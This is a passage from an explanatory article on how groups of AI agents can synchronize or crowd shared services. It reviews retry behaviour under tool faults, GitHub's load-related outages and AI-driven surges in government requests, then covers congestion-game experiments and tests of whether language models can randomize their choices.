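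A laboratory test had more mixed results. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks that required software tools. A program placed between the agent and the tools could return errors, corrupt results or delay answers. In 450 runs with such faults, the researchers recorded what the agent did after each of 1,302 failed calls.

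| Agent software | Called another tool | Called the same tool | Made no more calls | Average calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 68% | 21% | 11% | 8.3 |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% | 1.9 |
| All three | 57% | 21% | 22% | |

The same two models ran in all three programs, so the software around them accounts for much of the difference. MCP-Bench prompts the model for a new plan in every round, which makes another call more likely. In the other two, the model stops calling tools by writing an answer.

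The large share of switches supports tianpan.co's claim that agents look for a way around a failure. But each task used the tools of only one server, so an agent that switched tools still sent another request to the same server. If that server had been overloaded, 78% of failures would have added to its load, although only 21% led to ordinary retries.

But unlike clients in a retry storm, the agents did not make significantly more calls with faults than without them. Calls after a failure mostly replaced calls the agent would have made anyway. Long chains of retries were uncommon. The longest had 12 retries, and in 38 runs an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites another test in which agents did this in up to 22.2% of trials.

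These results may not apply to overloaded servers. About 91% of the faults in the test profile were permanent, so retrying could not help, whereas an overloaded server answers some requests and may recover. Iannillo and colleagues also tested agents separately, so they could not observe whether many agents would retry at the same time.

In the reasoning examined, the models never distinguished permanent faults from temporary ones. They usually attributed failures to their own formatting mistakes and retried with a small change. In one run, the model wrote that it could stop because all three of its tools had denied access, then continued until it ran out of turns. tianpan.co recommends a per-tool circuit breaker, which would prevent this by marking a failed tool as unavailable for the rest of the run. It also suggests labeling all calls that belong to one user's task, so that a server can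 limit their total number, whichever layer makes them.

The wording of an agent's instructions can change its response too. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models do when a call times out and they can't tell whether it succeeded. A safe retry reuses the original idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions when another key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the description was "Alternative key string". Two related models chose correctly every time. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was the first option on the list.

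If thousands of agents share a model and a prompt, such an effect changes all their retry rates together. Each agent would still decide independently, so the effect would bias their retry rates without synchronizing their timing. Even so, a small wording change in a popular framework could noticeably alter the load on a failing service.

Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose error rate rises after a failure because the failed attempt remains in the text it works from. If a task has ten steps and each fails 5% of the time, the first attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, the second attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Two attempts together succeed in about 74% of cases, compared with about 84% if the error rate had stayed the same. Starting the second attempt without the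 record of the first would avoid this, but the agent would lose any useful information about what went wrong.

### GitHub's growth and outages

In October 2025, GitHub, a site where developers store, review and test code, began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale, mainly because developers had been using agents much more since late December (GitHub, 2026). Monthly commits, or saved sets of code changes, then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). If they kept doubling every four months, they would grow tenfold in about 13 months and thirtyfold in about 20.

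The August figure works out to an average of about 1,100 commits a second, and random delays could not lower that average. Each change can also create much more work than a single request. A pull request, which proposes a change for review, may involve code storage, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases.

GitHub does not say what share of its traffic comes from agents, and growth is not the only explanation for its outages. Gergely, writing in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, obtained figures showing that GitHub's load had grown about 3.5-fold over two years. Gergely thinks most services should be able to handle that growth. Competitors such as GitLab and Bitbucket presumably saw similar growth but failed less often. GitHub also had many old systems and was moving to new data centers at the time. Its chief technology officer accepts that growth does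 not excuse the August outages.

The number of incidents per month varied widely. GitHub's April report (2026) lists two in January and ten in April. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two in September and eight in October. These totals are weak evidence about agents because they include every kind of fault. When GitHub announced the larger capacity plan, it described two April incidents. One was a programming error that undid some users' changes, and the other was an overload of its search system, probably caused by an attack. Most of the nine incidents in GitHub's May report (2026) had little to do with traffic. In one, an automated review suspended an account that GitHub's own software needed.

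The table covers five incidents in which load or capacity was a factor. They come from the May report, GitHub's June report (2026) and GitHub's August report (2026).

| Date | Stated cause | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Creating extra virtual machines exceeded an internal rate limit, and an unexpected error code kept backoff from starting | Too many requests from GitHub's own software |
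| 8 June | Abusive automated traffic from visitors who had not logged in | Growth in demand |
| 6 August | An update briefly removed capacity from a service near its limit, and machines later kept retrying invalid jobs | Too little capacity, then retries |
| 17 August | Traffic reached a new peak, one component did not scale up, and a bug in client software multiplied retries | Growth in demand, then a retry storm |
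| 26 August | A burst of events during the daily peak overloaded a database | Growth in demand, possibly with synchrony in time |

The outage of 17 August lasted more than seven hours. When traffic reached a new peak, a program that passed requests between services hit its limit, and requests backed up behind it. Several load balancers then ran out of room for new connections, so users and programs could not log in. Some client software for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, responded to the errors by sending many more login requests. Engineers had to block these requests and let traffic back in gradually. A software bug caused the retries, and GitHub's account contains no evidence that a model's output triggered them.

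Surfing Complexity's *GitHub has another tough day* (2026) likewise interprets the outage of 6 August as saturation, in which a service near its limit could not cope with a small loss of capacity. Only the burst of 26 August suggests that many clients acted together, but GitHub does not say who sent the events or how closely they coincided. The daily peak is loosely synchronized because people work at similar hours. The outage of 17 August began at 9:40 a.m. New York time. Jitter of a few minutes would hardly change a peak that lasts for hours.

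Retries contributed to overloads at GitHub before agents became common. GitHub (2021) reported that an inefficient query, together with retries and queues in its software, overloaded a database in August 2021. GitHub (2025) reported that in August 2025, retries first hid connection problems in its search system, then piled up and overwhelmed it.

To address these causes, GitHub added more than three million processor cores and is introducing retry limits, retry budgets and timeouts that vary. It also plans a circuit breaker that will reduce incoming work when a database shows signs of strain. Only the varying timeouts resemble jitter. GitHub already had backoff at the time of the 5 May incident, but the error code did not trigger it, which shows that a remedy also has to detect the fault.

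### More and longer requests to governments

Government offices have a similar problem with much slower requests. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as AI agents causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests that seriously strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. They searched 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of them, including court claims, benefit applications and requests for government records.

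Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if it had a plausible mechanism, evidence of changed demand, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Government officials made this attribution in 69% of cases. These attributions are useful evidence, but they don't prove that AI caused the increases, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims and say that the number of cases does not measure how common flooding is.

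In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write text with little effort. In almost all, they handled the rest of the process themselves, and there was no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. The number of requests rose in 60% of cases and their complexity in 90%; both rose in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Such letters add to the total work even if the number of requests stays the same, and a limit on requests per person would not stop them.

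These findings don't show that requests were synchronized, because the dataset records yearly totals, which would look the same whether requests arrived evenly or all on one day. Deadlines for public comments could produce a rush, and a few cases involved organized campaigns, but Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how closely submissions coincided. They also did not test whether people who used the same model made the same choices. Random delays would help little with a year-long rise in court cases.

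Many of these services had relied on the effort of applying to keep demand down. Writing a legal complaint, for example, took time and knowledge, which limited requests as a rate limit does, though no one had designed it to. Language models reduce that effort. Governments can limit requests again with fees, identity checks or in-person appointments, and in 17% of the cases they had already added such an obstacle. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to work in most cases but warn that they also deter poorer people and those with little experience of digital services. Simpler forms and faster processing avoid this drawback but take longer to introduce.

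### Do agents spread themselves out?

Differences in users, prompts and response times may spread agents out enough to make deliberate jitter unnecessary. Claude Code starts a scheduled task only when the session is idle, so users who are busy at 9:00 get their results later. When a user sets no interval for a repeated task, the model picks a wait between one minute and one hour based on how the work is going. Iannillo and colleagues' results also support this argument. Even with the same two models, agents reacted differently to failures, and the software around the model strongly affected how often they stopped.

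This variation spreads out only the requests that agents make after the model first responds. If 100,000 tasks start at 9:00, the model provider receives all their first requests at about the same time. Suppose the model takes between 10 and 70 seconds to answer, with all times in that range equally likely. The agents' next requests, perhaps to GitHub or a shop, then arrive at about 1,700 a second. That is far better than 100,000 at once, but a website that can handle 500 a second would still need them spread over more than three minutes.

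Time zones also spread the load only partly. They distribute daily tasks set for 9:00 local time over many hours, though unevenly, because users are not evenly spread around the world. They do little for hourly tasks, because most time zones differ by whole hours, so each hour starts at the same moment in most places.

An outage can also synchronize agents whose requests were spread out over time. Agents with different tasks may fail together and, if their software uses the same fixed delays, retry together.

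Anthropic and OpenClaw both added jitter to scheduled tasks, evidently because they did not think natural variation was enough to spread out the load, but neither project's documentation reports how large the surges were. A provider could measure this by comparing the request rate in the first seconds of each hour with the average rate for the whole hour, separately for agents and people. GitHub's reports contain no such comparison, so they cannot show whether agents made its traffic more synchronized or only larger.

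## Experiments with AI agents that share roads or limited capacity

A laboratory game can separate the effects of synchronized agents from those of traffic growth, which GitHub's reports cannot. Usually, a fixed number of agents choose between a few options at the same moment. Total demand and timing are the same in every run, so any difference in crowding comes from the agents' choices.

### Games about avoiding a crowd

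In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more players choose it. *The minority game* (2007), a review of such games in economics, notes that players have to "coordinate to differentiate".

The best-known example is the El Farol bar problem, published in 1994 by the economist W. Brian Arthur and named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Suppose 100 people decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar that is pleasant with up to 60 guests and unpleasant with more. They know only how many people went in earlier weeks. If they all expect next week to be like the last one, all 100 go after a quiet week and then all stay home the week after that. Any definite forecast that everyone shares leads them to act in a way that makes it wrong. If each person instead goes with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, attendance is between about 50 and 70 in most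 weeks.

Arthur's simulated guests used various forecasting rules, each relying on whichever of its own rules had worked best recently. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, explain that attendance fluctuated around the bar's limit and that the variety of rules kept the guests from falling into a cycle of full and empty weeks.

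In the minority game, a simpler version from 1997, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Polenakis and colleagues also describe a game with as many restaurants as customers, in which customers get lunch only if nobody else picks the same restaurant. If they choose at random, about 37% (1/e) get lunch. The same fraction appears on a busy Ethernet cable, where a station succeeds only if no other station transmits at the same time.

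A common benchmark for these games is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could gain by changing only their own behavior. But knowing the equilibrium isn't enough to predict whether players will reach it. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) compared several standard models of learning in the minority game and found that their predictions differed considerably. Researchers therefore have to test language-model agents to find out how they behave.

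### Three or four agents and one resource

Mori and Johnson ran a small version of the El Farol problem 43 times, with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds per run. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a resource with one or two units available. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and there were enough, or if it held back and the others requested more than were available. Otherwise it lost a point.

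Mori and Johnson compared language models with a benchmark group of agents that each request a unit at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two units, that probability is one half, and three or more agents request a unit, overloading the system, in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

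Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may do worse because they find the same patterns in the same short history. Their comparison of model sizes is weak evidence for this, because the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the software added randomness. They also report no confidence intervals or significance tests. In groups of three with one unit to share, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Personality alone therefore had a much larger effect than the 19-point gap between model sizes, and a few more optimists among the larger models could have produced that gap.

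The benchmark is also demanding because it serves the group's interest, while the prompt told each agent to maximize its own points. By a hand calculation for four agents and two units, selfish agents who all use the same probability are in equilibrium when each requests a unit about 65% of the time. They would then overload the system in 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. Only the larger models did clearly worse than these selfish but independent players.

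The agents also didn't have to move together to cause an overload. In the groups with a single personality, the agents' moves were nearly uncorrelated, even among the optimists, who each requested a unit almost every time. The formula for correlated clients misses this kind of crowding, which comes from a shared bias.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another. Mori and Johnson report that the agents formed social groups and that attendance settled slightly above the bar's limit.

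### Fifty agents on two roads

A larger experiment shows more clearly how shared information can align choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents commute over two identical roads for 60 simulated days. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode turned off. A road that carries n of N drivers takes

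20 + 80n/N minutes

If p is the share of drivers on one road, the average over all drivers is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

An even split gives an average travel time of 60 minutes, and the average approaches 100 as traffic shifts onto one road. If every driver chooses by coin toss, the split is rarely even, and the expected average is 60 + 40/N minutes for N drivers, or 60.8 minutes for 50 drivers.

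On the first day, the program assigned roads at random. After that, each agent received its own roads and travel times from up to five previous days, along with the same traffic broadcast as every other agent. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs for each broadcast.

| Broadcast | Average travel time | Agents who took the previous day's emptier road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 96% |
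| Both roads' travel times from the previous day | 71 minutes | 69% |
| A tip that names the less crowded road | 64 minutes | 54% |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may see it and switch | 95 minutes | 4% |

The first and last broadcasts produced almost the same delay in opposite ways. Without a broadcast, the agents reacted to their own last trip. In one run, they split 21 to 29 on the first day and 29 to 21 on the second. The slower road then lost all 29 of its drivers and gained only two from the faster one, making the split 2 to 48. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every day. Like Floyd and Jacobson's routers, the agents synchronized without a common signal, because each one's choice affected the others' travel times.

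With the warning, the crowd stayed on one road. Suppose 47 agents are on the crowded road and three on the other.

- The crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes.
- The other road takes 20 + 80 × 3/50 = 24.8 minutes.
- An agent that switches alone becomes the fourth driver on the emptier road and needs 26.4 minutes, so it saves almost 69.
- If 22 agents switch, everyone needs 60 minutes.
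- If all 47 switch, everyone needs 100.

The agents evidently expected something like the last case. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its choice. Nearly all of them stayed put to avoid the rush they predicted, so no rush occurred. Almost every agent could have gained by switching alone, which means the situation was not a Nash equilibrium. Yet none of the ten groups left it when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 days.

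### More information does not reliably help

Experience did little to correct the agents. In groups of 20 that received the warning, an agent that had a fast trip on the emptier road almost always returned to the crowded one the next day. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning, which showed how much faster the other road had been, lowered the average travel time only from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding them to the plain tip raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents then followed the tip.

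In some runs, Ezaki and colleagues also replaced the warning with travel times halfway through. The next day, at least 96% of the agents took the road that had been nearly empty, so the traffic jam moved there. Travel times took several more days to fall to around 70 minutes. An operator who corrects a misleading message for all agents at once can therefore cause a new crowd.

Simpler programs also overreact to shared numbers. For comparison, the researchers programmed drivers that estimate each road's travel time and tend to choose the faster one. Without a broadcast, these drivers stayed close to an even split. When they received broadcast travel times, they swung back and forth between the roads, with about 94% of them on one road on an average day, which was worse than the GPT agents.

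An earlier experiment also found that agents can behave more stably when given less information. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) varied how they described past rounds of a routing game to identical agents. Play was more stable and closer to equilibrium when agents received a summary instead of a full transcript and learned little about the others' choices. Telling agents how much time a better choice would have saved, rather than only how long their trip took, also helped.

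### Other models, and warnings for only some agents

The warning affected other models too, but usually less. Ezaki and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five pairs of runs each. About a quarter of these agents took the emptier road with the plain tip, and 13% did with the warning. Average travel time rose by only about three minutes for Claude and five for Gemini. Both models had already leaned toward the crowded road before the warning, and their choices varied less from day to day after it, which offset part of the added travel time.

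Turning on GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning mode reduced the problem. With the warning, groups averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with about 92 without reasoning. But a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck on one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, both with the plain tip (averaging 92 minutes) and with the warning (90 minutes). Neither a newer model nor more reasoning reliably prevents crowding, so a developer who changes models would have to test the whole group again.

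It worked better to warn only some of the agents than to warn all or none of them. In groups of 20, the unwarned agents received the previous day's travel times instead.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 69 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 95 minutes |

This happens because the two messages have opposite effects. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the emptier road, but only 4% of those that receive the warning do. If a share x of the agents receives the warning and the rest see travel times, then 0.70(1 − x) + 0.04x of them should choose that road, which is one half when x is about 0.30. The actual splits were less even than this calculation predicts because the agents also behaved differently when the two groups shared the roads.

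Germany's staggered thresholds for solar inverters also give similar devices different settings so that they don't all react at once. In both cases, someone has to choose the mix centrally. The right share of warnings also depends on the model and would change if the model's behavior changed.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people, in groups of 20, to play the same game for 40 rounds. Players received a fixed payment and a bonus of up to two pounds for short travel times. Groups that saw travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that saw the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Twenty drivers choosing by coin toss would average 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively, with the same two broadcasts.

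Some people regularly took the emptier road and others regularly avoided it, rather than each choosing at random. Their habits in the first half of the game largely predicted those in the second, and across the group these differences nearly canceled out. The agents were much more alike. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the emptier road on fewer than one day in ten. Varied habits are a plausible explanation for the people's success, but the experiment did not isolate them as the cause.

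In a second study, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average | Agents' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

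With 15 agents, the people gradually learned that one road was nearly always faster, and they chose it 91% of the time. This was close to the best they could do. If all 15 agents take one road, the trip takes them 80 minutes, while the five people on the other road take 40.

The group average looks acceptable in the first two rows, but it doesn't show who is harmed by the crowding. If real agents behaved this way, people who delegated a choice to an agent would lose time relative to those who chose for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues present this only as a possibility, since their experiment assigned costs to seats in a game, not to real clients.

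The researchers list several other limits. There were only two roads, both identical, and drivers learned their travel times immediately. Every prompt, including those without a warning, asked the agent to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged agents to try to outguess one another. No group combined different AI models. The human and all-agent groups ran at different times and with different incentives. In the mixed study, the number of agents was linked to the order in which people arrived, and the researchers approved some of the later groups after seeing early results. The comparison between groups with different mixes of humans and agents is therefore less reliable than the comparison between broadcasts, where the result held in all ten pairs of runs.

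### Why random delays do nothing here

Suppose each of the 50 agents waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it names its road. The program counts the choices only after the last agent has answered, and the agents can't see each other's choices, so a group that would have split 47 to 3 without the wait still does. For the same reason, copies of a model don't spread over the roads just because they answer at slightly different speeds.

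Choosing a road at random helps because it changes p, the only variable in the travel-time formula. If every agent tosses a coin, the average falls from about 95 minutes to 60.8. No definite instruction given to all 50 agents can achieve this, because they would all take the same road.

Jitter is also a random choice, but among times. On a real road, leaving half an hour later can avoid a traffic jam, so random departure times would help there, though they would not lead drivers to use a road that they all avoid.

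A delay could also help indirectly if agents that act later can see how busy each option already is. This works only if the information is up to date and the agents respond to it in different ways.

### A server that has recovered

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) also tested a problem closer to the restarting server. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, they gave 16 agents one job each and two servers to choose from. Each round, server A could process six jobs and server B two. The servers rejected any excess jobs, which agents could resubmit in the next round.

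When every agent saw accurate counts of the requests each server had received, all 16 GPT-6 Luna agents in a group chose server A. The ten that A rejected then all moved to server B, which had been idle, and the eight that B rejected all returned to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

In the main experiment, A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. At first the agents avoided A, the opposite of a thundering herd. A program sent every job to B for two rounds, and then GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose freely. None of their 1,152 decisions went to A unless the prompt explained that A might recover. In full runs that showed request counts, a 69-word explanation cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

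The agents herded once they learned of a success. With nine jobs and one round left, the researchers showed every agent a record of one job that A had completed. The group could still finish eight jobs by sending, for example, seven to A and two to B. Haiku sent all nine to A, which completed six, while B received none. Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem.

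Tossing a fair coin would work poorly here because A has three times B's capacity. If the agents choose independently, the best they can do is pick A with a probability of about 74%, which completes 7.4 jobs on average. Reliably completing eight would require someone to assign the jobs, because with independent choices too many agents sometimes pick the same server by chance.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt, with no instructions on how to use it.

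| Jobs completed, on average | No number | Same number for all nine agents | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.25 |

The researchers used the same prompts for the second and third columns and changed only how they grouped them. Sol and Gemini also chose A about equally often in both cases. Agents in the same group needed different numbers, just as retrying clients need different delays. When all the Sol agents in a group shared a number, they tended to respond to it the same way, and some groups sent most of their requests to the small server.

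The method did not work for every model. Haiku always chose A regardless of the numbers, and the numbers made little difference to Luna. An explicit rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A raised Haiku's result to about 7.5 jobs. A looser rule that let the rest choose freely lowered Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of those agents also went to B.

Agents that all choose the same server do not always waste capacity. When only six jobs were left, or the agents had two rounds instead of one, Haiku still sent every job to server A and finished them all. Operators therefore need to compare the demand on each server with what it can process before the deadline.

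### Matching is easier than differing

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model avoid each other when they know they are copies. Each of 13 models played single rounds against itself, and the players could not communicate. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium with the lowest total payoff.

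Many of the 11 smaller models with downloadable weights did well when both players gained by choosing the same option, but several of the same models scored below −0.5 when the players gained by choosing different ones. If both copies reason alike, they will tend to make the same choice, which hurts them in the second kind of game. The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored well in both. The program ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have given them a way to choose differently.

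The results for groups were less encouraging. In congestion games with four to six agents and two options, the best two of the smaller models scored about 0.5, but most of the others scored below 0. With three options, even the best two scored slightly below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the commercial models in groups because of the cost. Those models' success with one partner does not show that they could spread themselves across the options in a larger group, and Ezaki's experiments, which included Gemini 3.5 Flash and different OpenAI models, give reason to doubt it.

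### One agent per user, or one for everyone

A central agent could avoid the problem by assigning everyone a place. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a central agent that received every user's request with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The experiments used up to five models in four simulated workplaces. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

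| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% |
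| A group meal or trip | One user's special request honored | About half as often as the coordinator | |

Synchrony explains little of this gap. With the computing budget, the larger teams did too little. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. Low scores were also associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

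Random choice would not have solved this problem either, because the researchers' jobs needed more computing than the budget allowed and had to be chosen by importance. In the code queue, the coordinator almost always put more valuable work first, while separate agents did so in fewer than half of the comparisons. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value.

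In the group meals and trips, agents often placed the final order too early. Another agent had nearly always sent the ordering agent the special request, but the ordering agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. The delay had to last until the agent had read its messages, so a random delay would sometimes have been too short.

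Communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages. Clearer instructions worked best there, raising the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. These instructions told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.

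The comparison favors the coordinator in one respect because it starts with all the information that separate agents have to exchange. Paliskara and colleagues also note that a team lead is not always available when agents meet in systems that nobody designed as a whole. Competing customers, for example, may have no reason to let one agent decide for all of them.

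## Whether language models can randomize for themselves

Jitter works only if each client can draw a random number independently of the others. Ordinary software does this in one line of code. But when a language model decides which server to use or how long to wait, the randomness has to come from the model's own answer unless something outside the model supplies it. In experiments, models mostly could not simulate a coin toss, even though software samples their words at random. This matters because coin tosses would have prevented the traffic jams among the agents on two roads.

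### Following a given probability

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose between two letters with given probabilities, such as J with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3. Foster tested nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, used a new conversation for each decision, and varied the letters and their order.

With reasoning turned on, the models almost always picked the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so every time the two probabilities differed. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 46 of 3,840.

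Suppose a developer tells 10,000 agents to reconnect to a server with a probability of 1% each second, which would spread the reconnections over several minutes. Agents that behaved like these models would never reconnect. If the developer raised the probability to 60%, they would all reconnect in the first second.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and they used it in nearly every decision. The table shows how far each model's choices were from the instructed probability, in percentage points, averaged over the nine probabilities. Even perfect random draws would differ slightly from the instructed probabilities because the number of decisions was limited.

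| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The models' written reasoning suggests some of what went wrong without the tool. Nemotron wrote in 88% of its replies that it could not produce a random result. Gemma 4 described the outcome of an imaginary draw in about 65% of its replies, but it never picked the less likely letter. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 points to 18.4.

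An even overall split can also be misleading. Told to choose each letter half the time, Gemini picked the letter named in the instruction in 51% of decisions, but it did so 35% of the time when that letter was listed first and 67% when it was listed second. Foster's varied prompts averaged out this bias, whereas thousands of copies of one product would normally share a single prompt and so have the same bias.

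In another test, the models saw a list of their own earlier choices. Five of the six then came close to an even split at 50%, but they did it by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each letter, which coin tosses would produce only about a quarter of the time. If a thousand agents started on the same server and then alternated between two, each would use both servers equally, but they would all move back and forth together.

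Larger models have the same difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, told four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose between two states with a probability given by a formula from physics. They always returned the more probable state, although two of them gave the correct probability in their reasoning. One reply included the sentence "I have no random number generator here". When a tool supplied a random number, the models' choices followed the formula.

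### Deciding what to randomize

In these tasks, someone else had already chosen the probability. Foster also tested whether models choose good probabilities themselves, using a game with two players, Row and Column. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. The prizes are listed below as multiples of a base amount.

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
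| Row chooses Top | Row gets k, Column gets 1 | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 |
| Row chooses Bottom | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 | Row gets 2, Column gets 1 |

If Row chooses Top with probability p, Column's expected payoff is p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p is one half. At any other value, one option is better for Column, who can take advantage by choosing it. In equilibrium, Row therefore chooses Top half the time, however large the prize k is.

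At k = 8 without the tool, the models instead chose Top, the option with the large prize, in at least 95% of replies, about as often as people had in an earlier experiment. In many replies, they worked out the equilibrium first. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read in full, the model calculated it correctly and then argued for a single choice.

The random-number tool helped only some of the models. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision and Luna in most, and both came close enough to the equilibrium that Foster could not detect a profit for an opponent who had studied them. Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where its two options looked equally good, but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8. Nemotron drew numbers in 94% of decisions at the higher prizes but still chose badly as Column. An opponent could gain 4% to 14% against Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen3.8 and Gemini. A model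 with access to random numbers can therefore carry out a random strategy, but it may pick the wrong probabilities or not use the numbers at all.

Agents that crowd a server have no opponent trying to exploit them, but they also need a suitable probability for each server and a way to act on it. Foster recommends that when the right probabilities are known, the person who delegates the decision should state them and supply the tool for acting on them.

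Wang found a similar difference between models in a cooperative task. Each of 81 agents on a grid chose one of three roles and tried to differ from its six neighbors. An agent can get stuck when it still has a conflict but every change would create more. Wang offered the agents a die that they could weight as they liked, with no advice on when to roll it. When tested on single positions of this kind, Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to make a temporarily worse move in 21 of 96 cases, while the other three models almost never did. On the full grid, Opus removed all conflicts in both of its runs. The other models, with one run each, still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds.

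### When agents use an identifier as a random number

Reasoning models sometimes use something in their prompt as a substitute for a random number. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) showed that this can work well for one agent but fail for a group.

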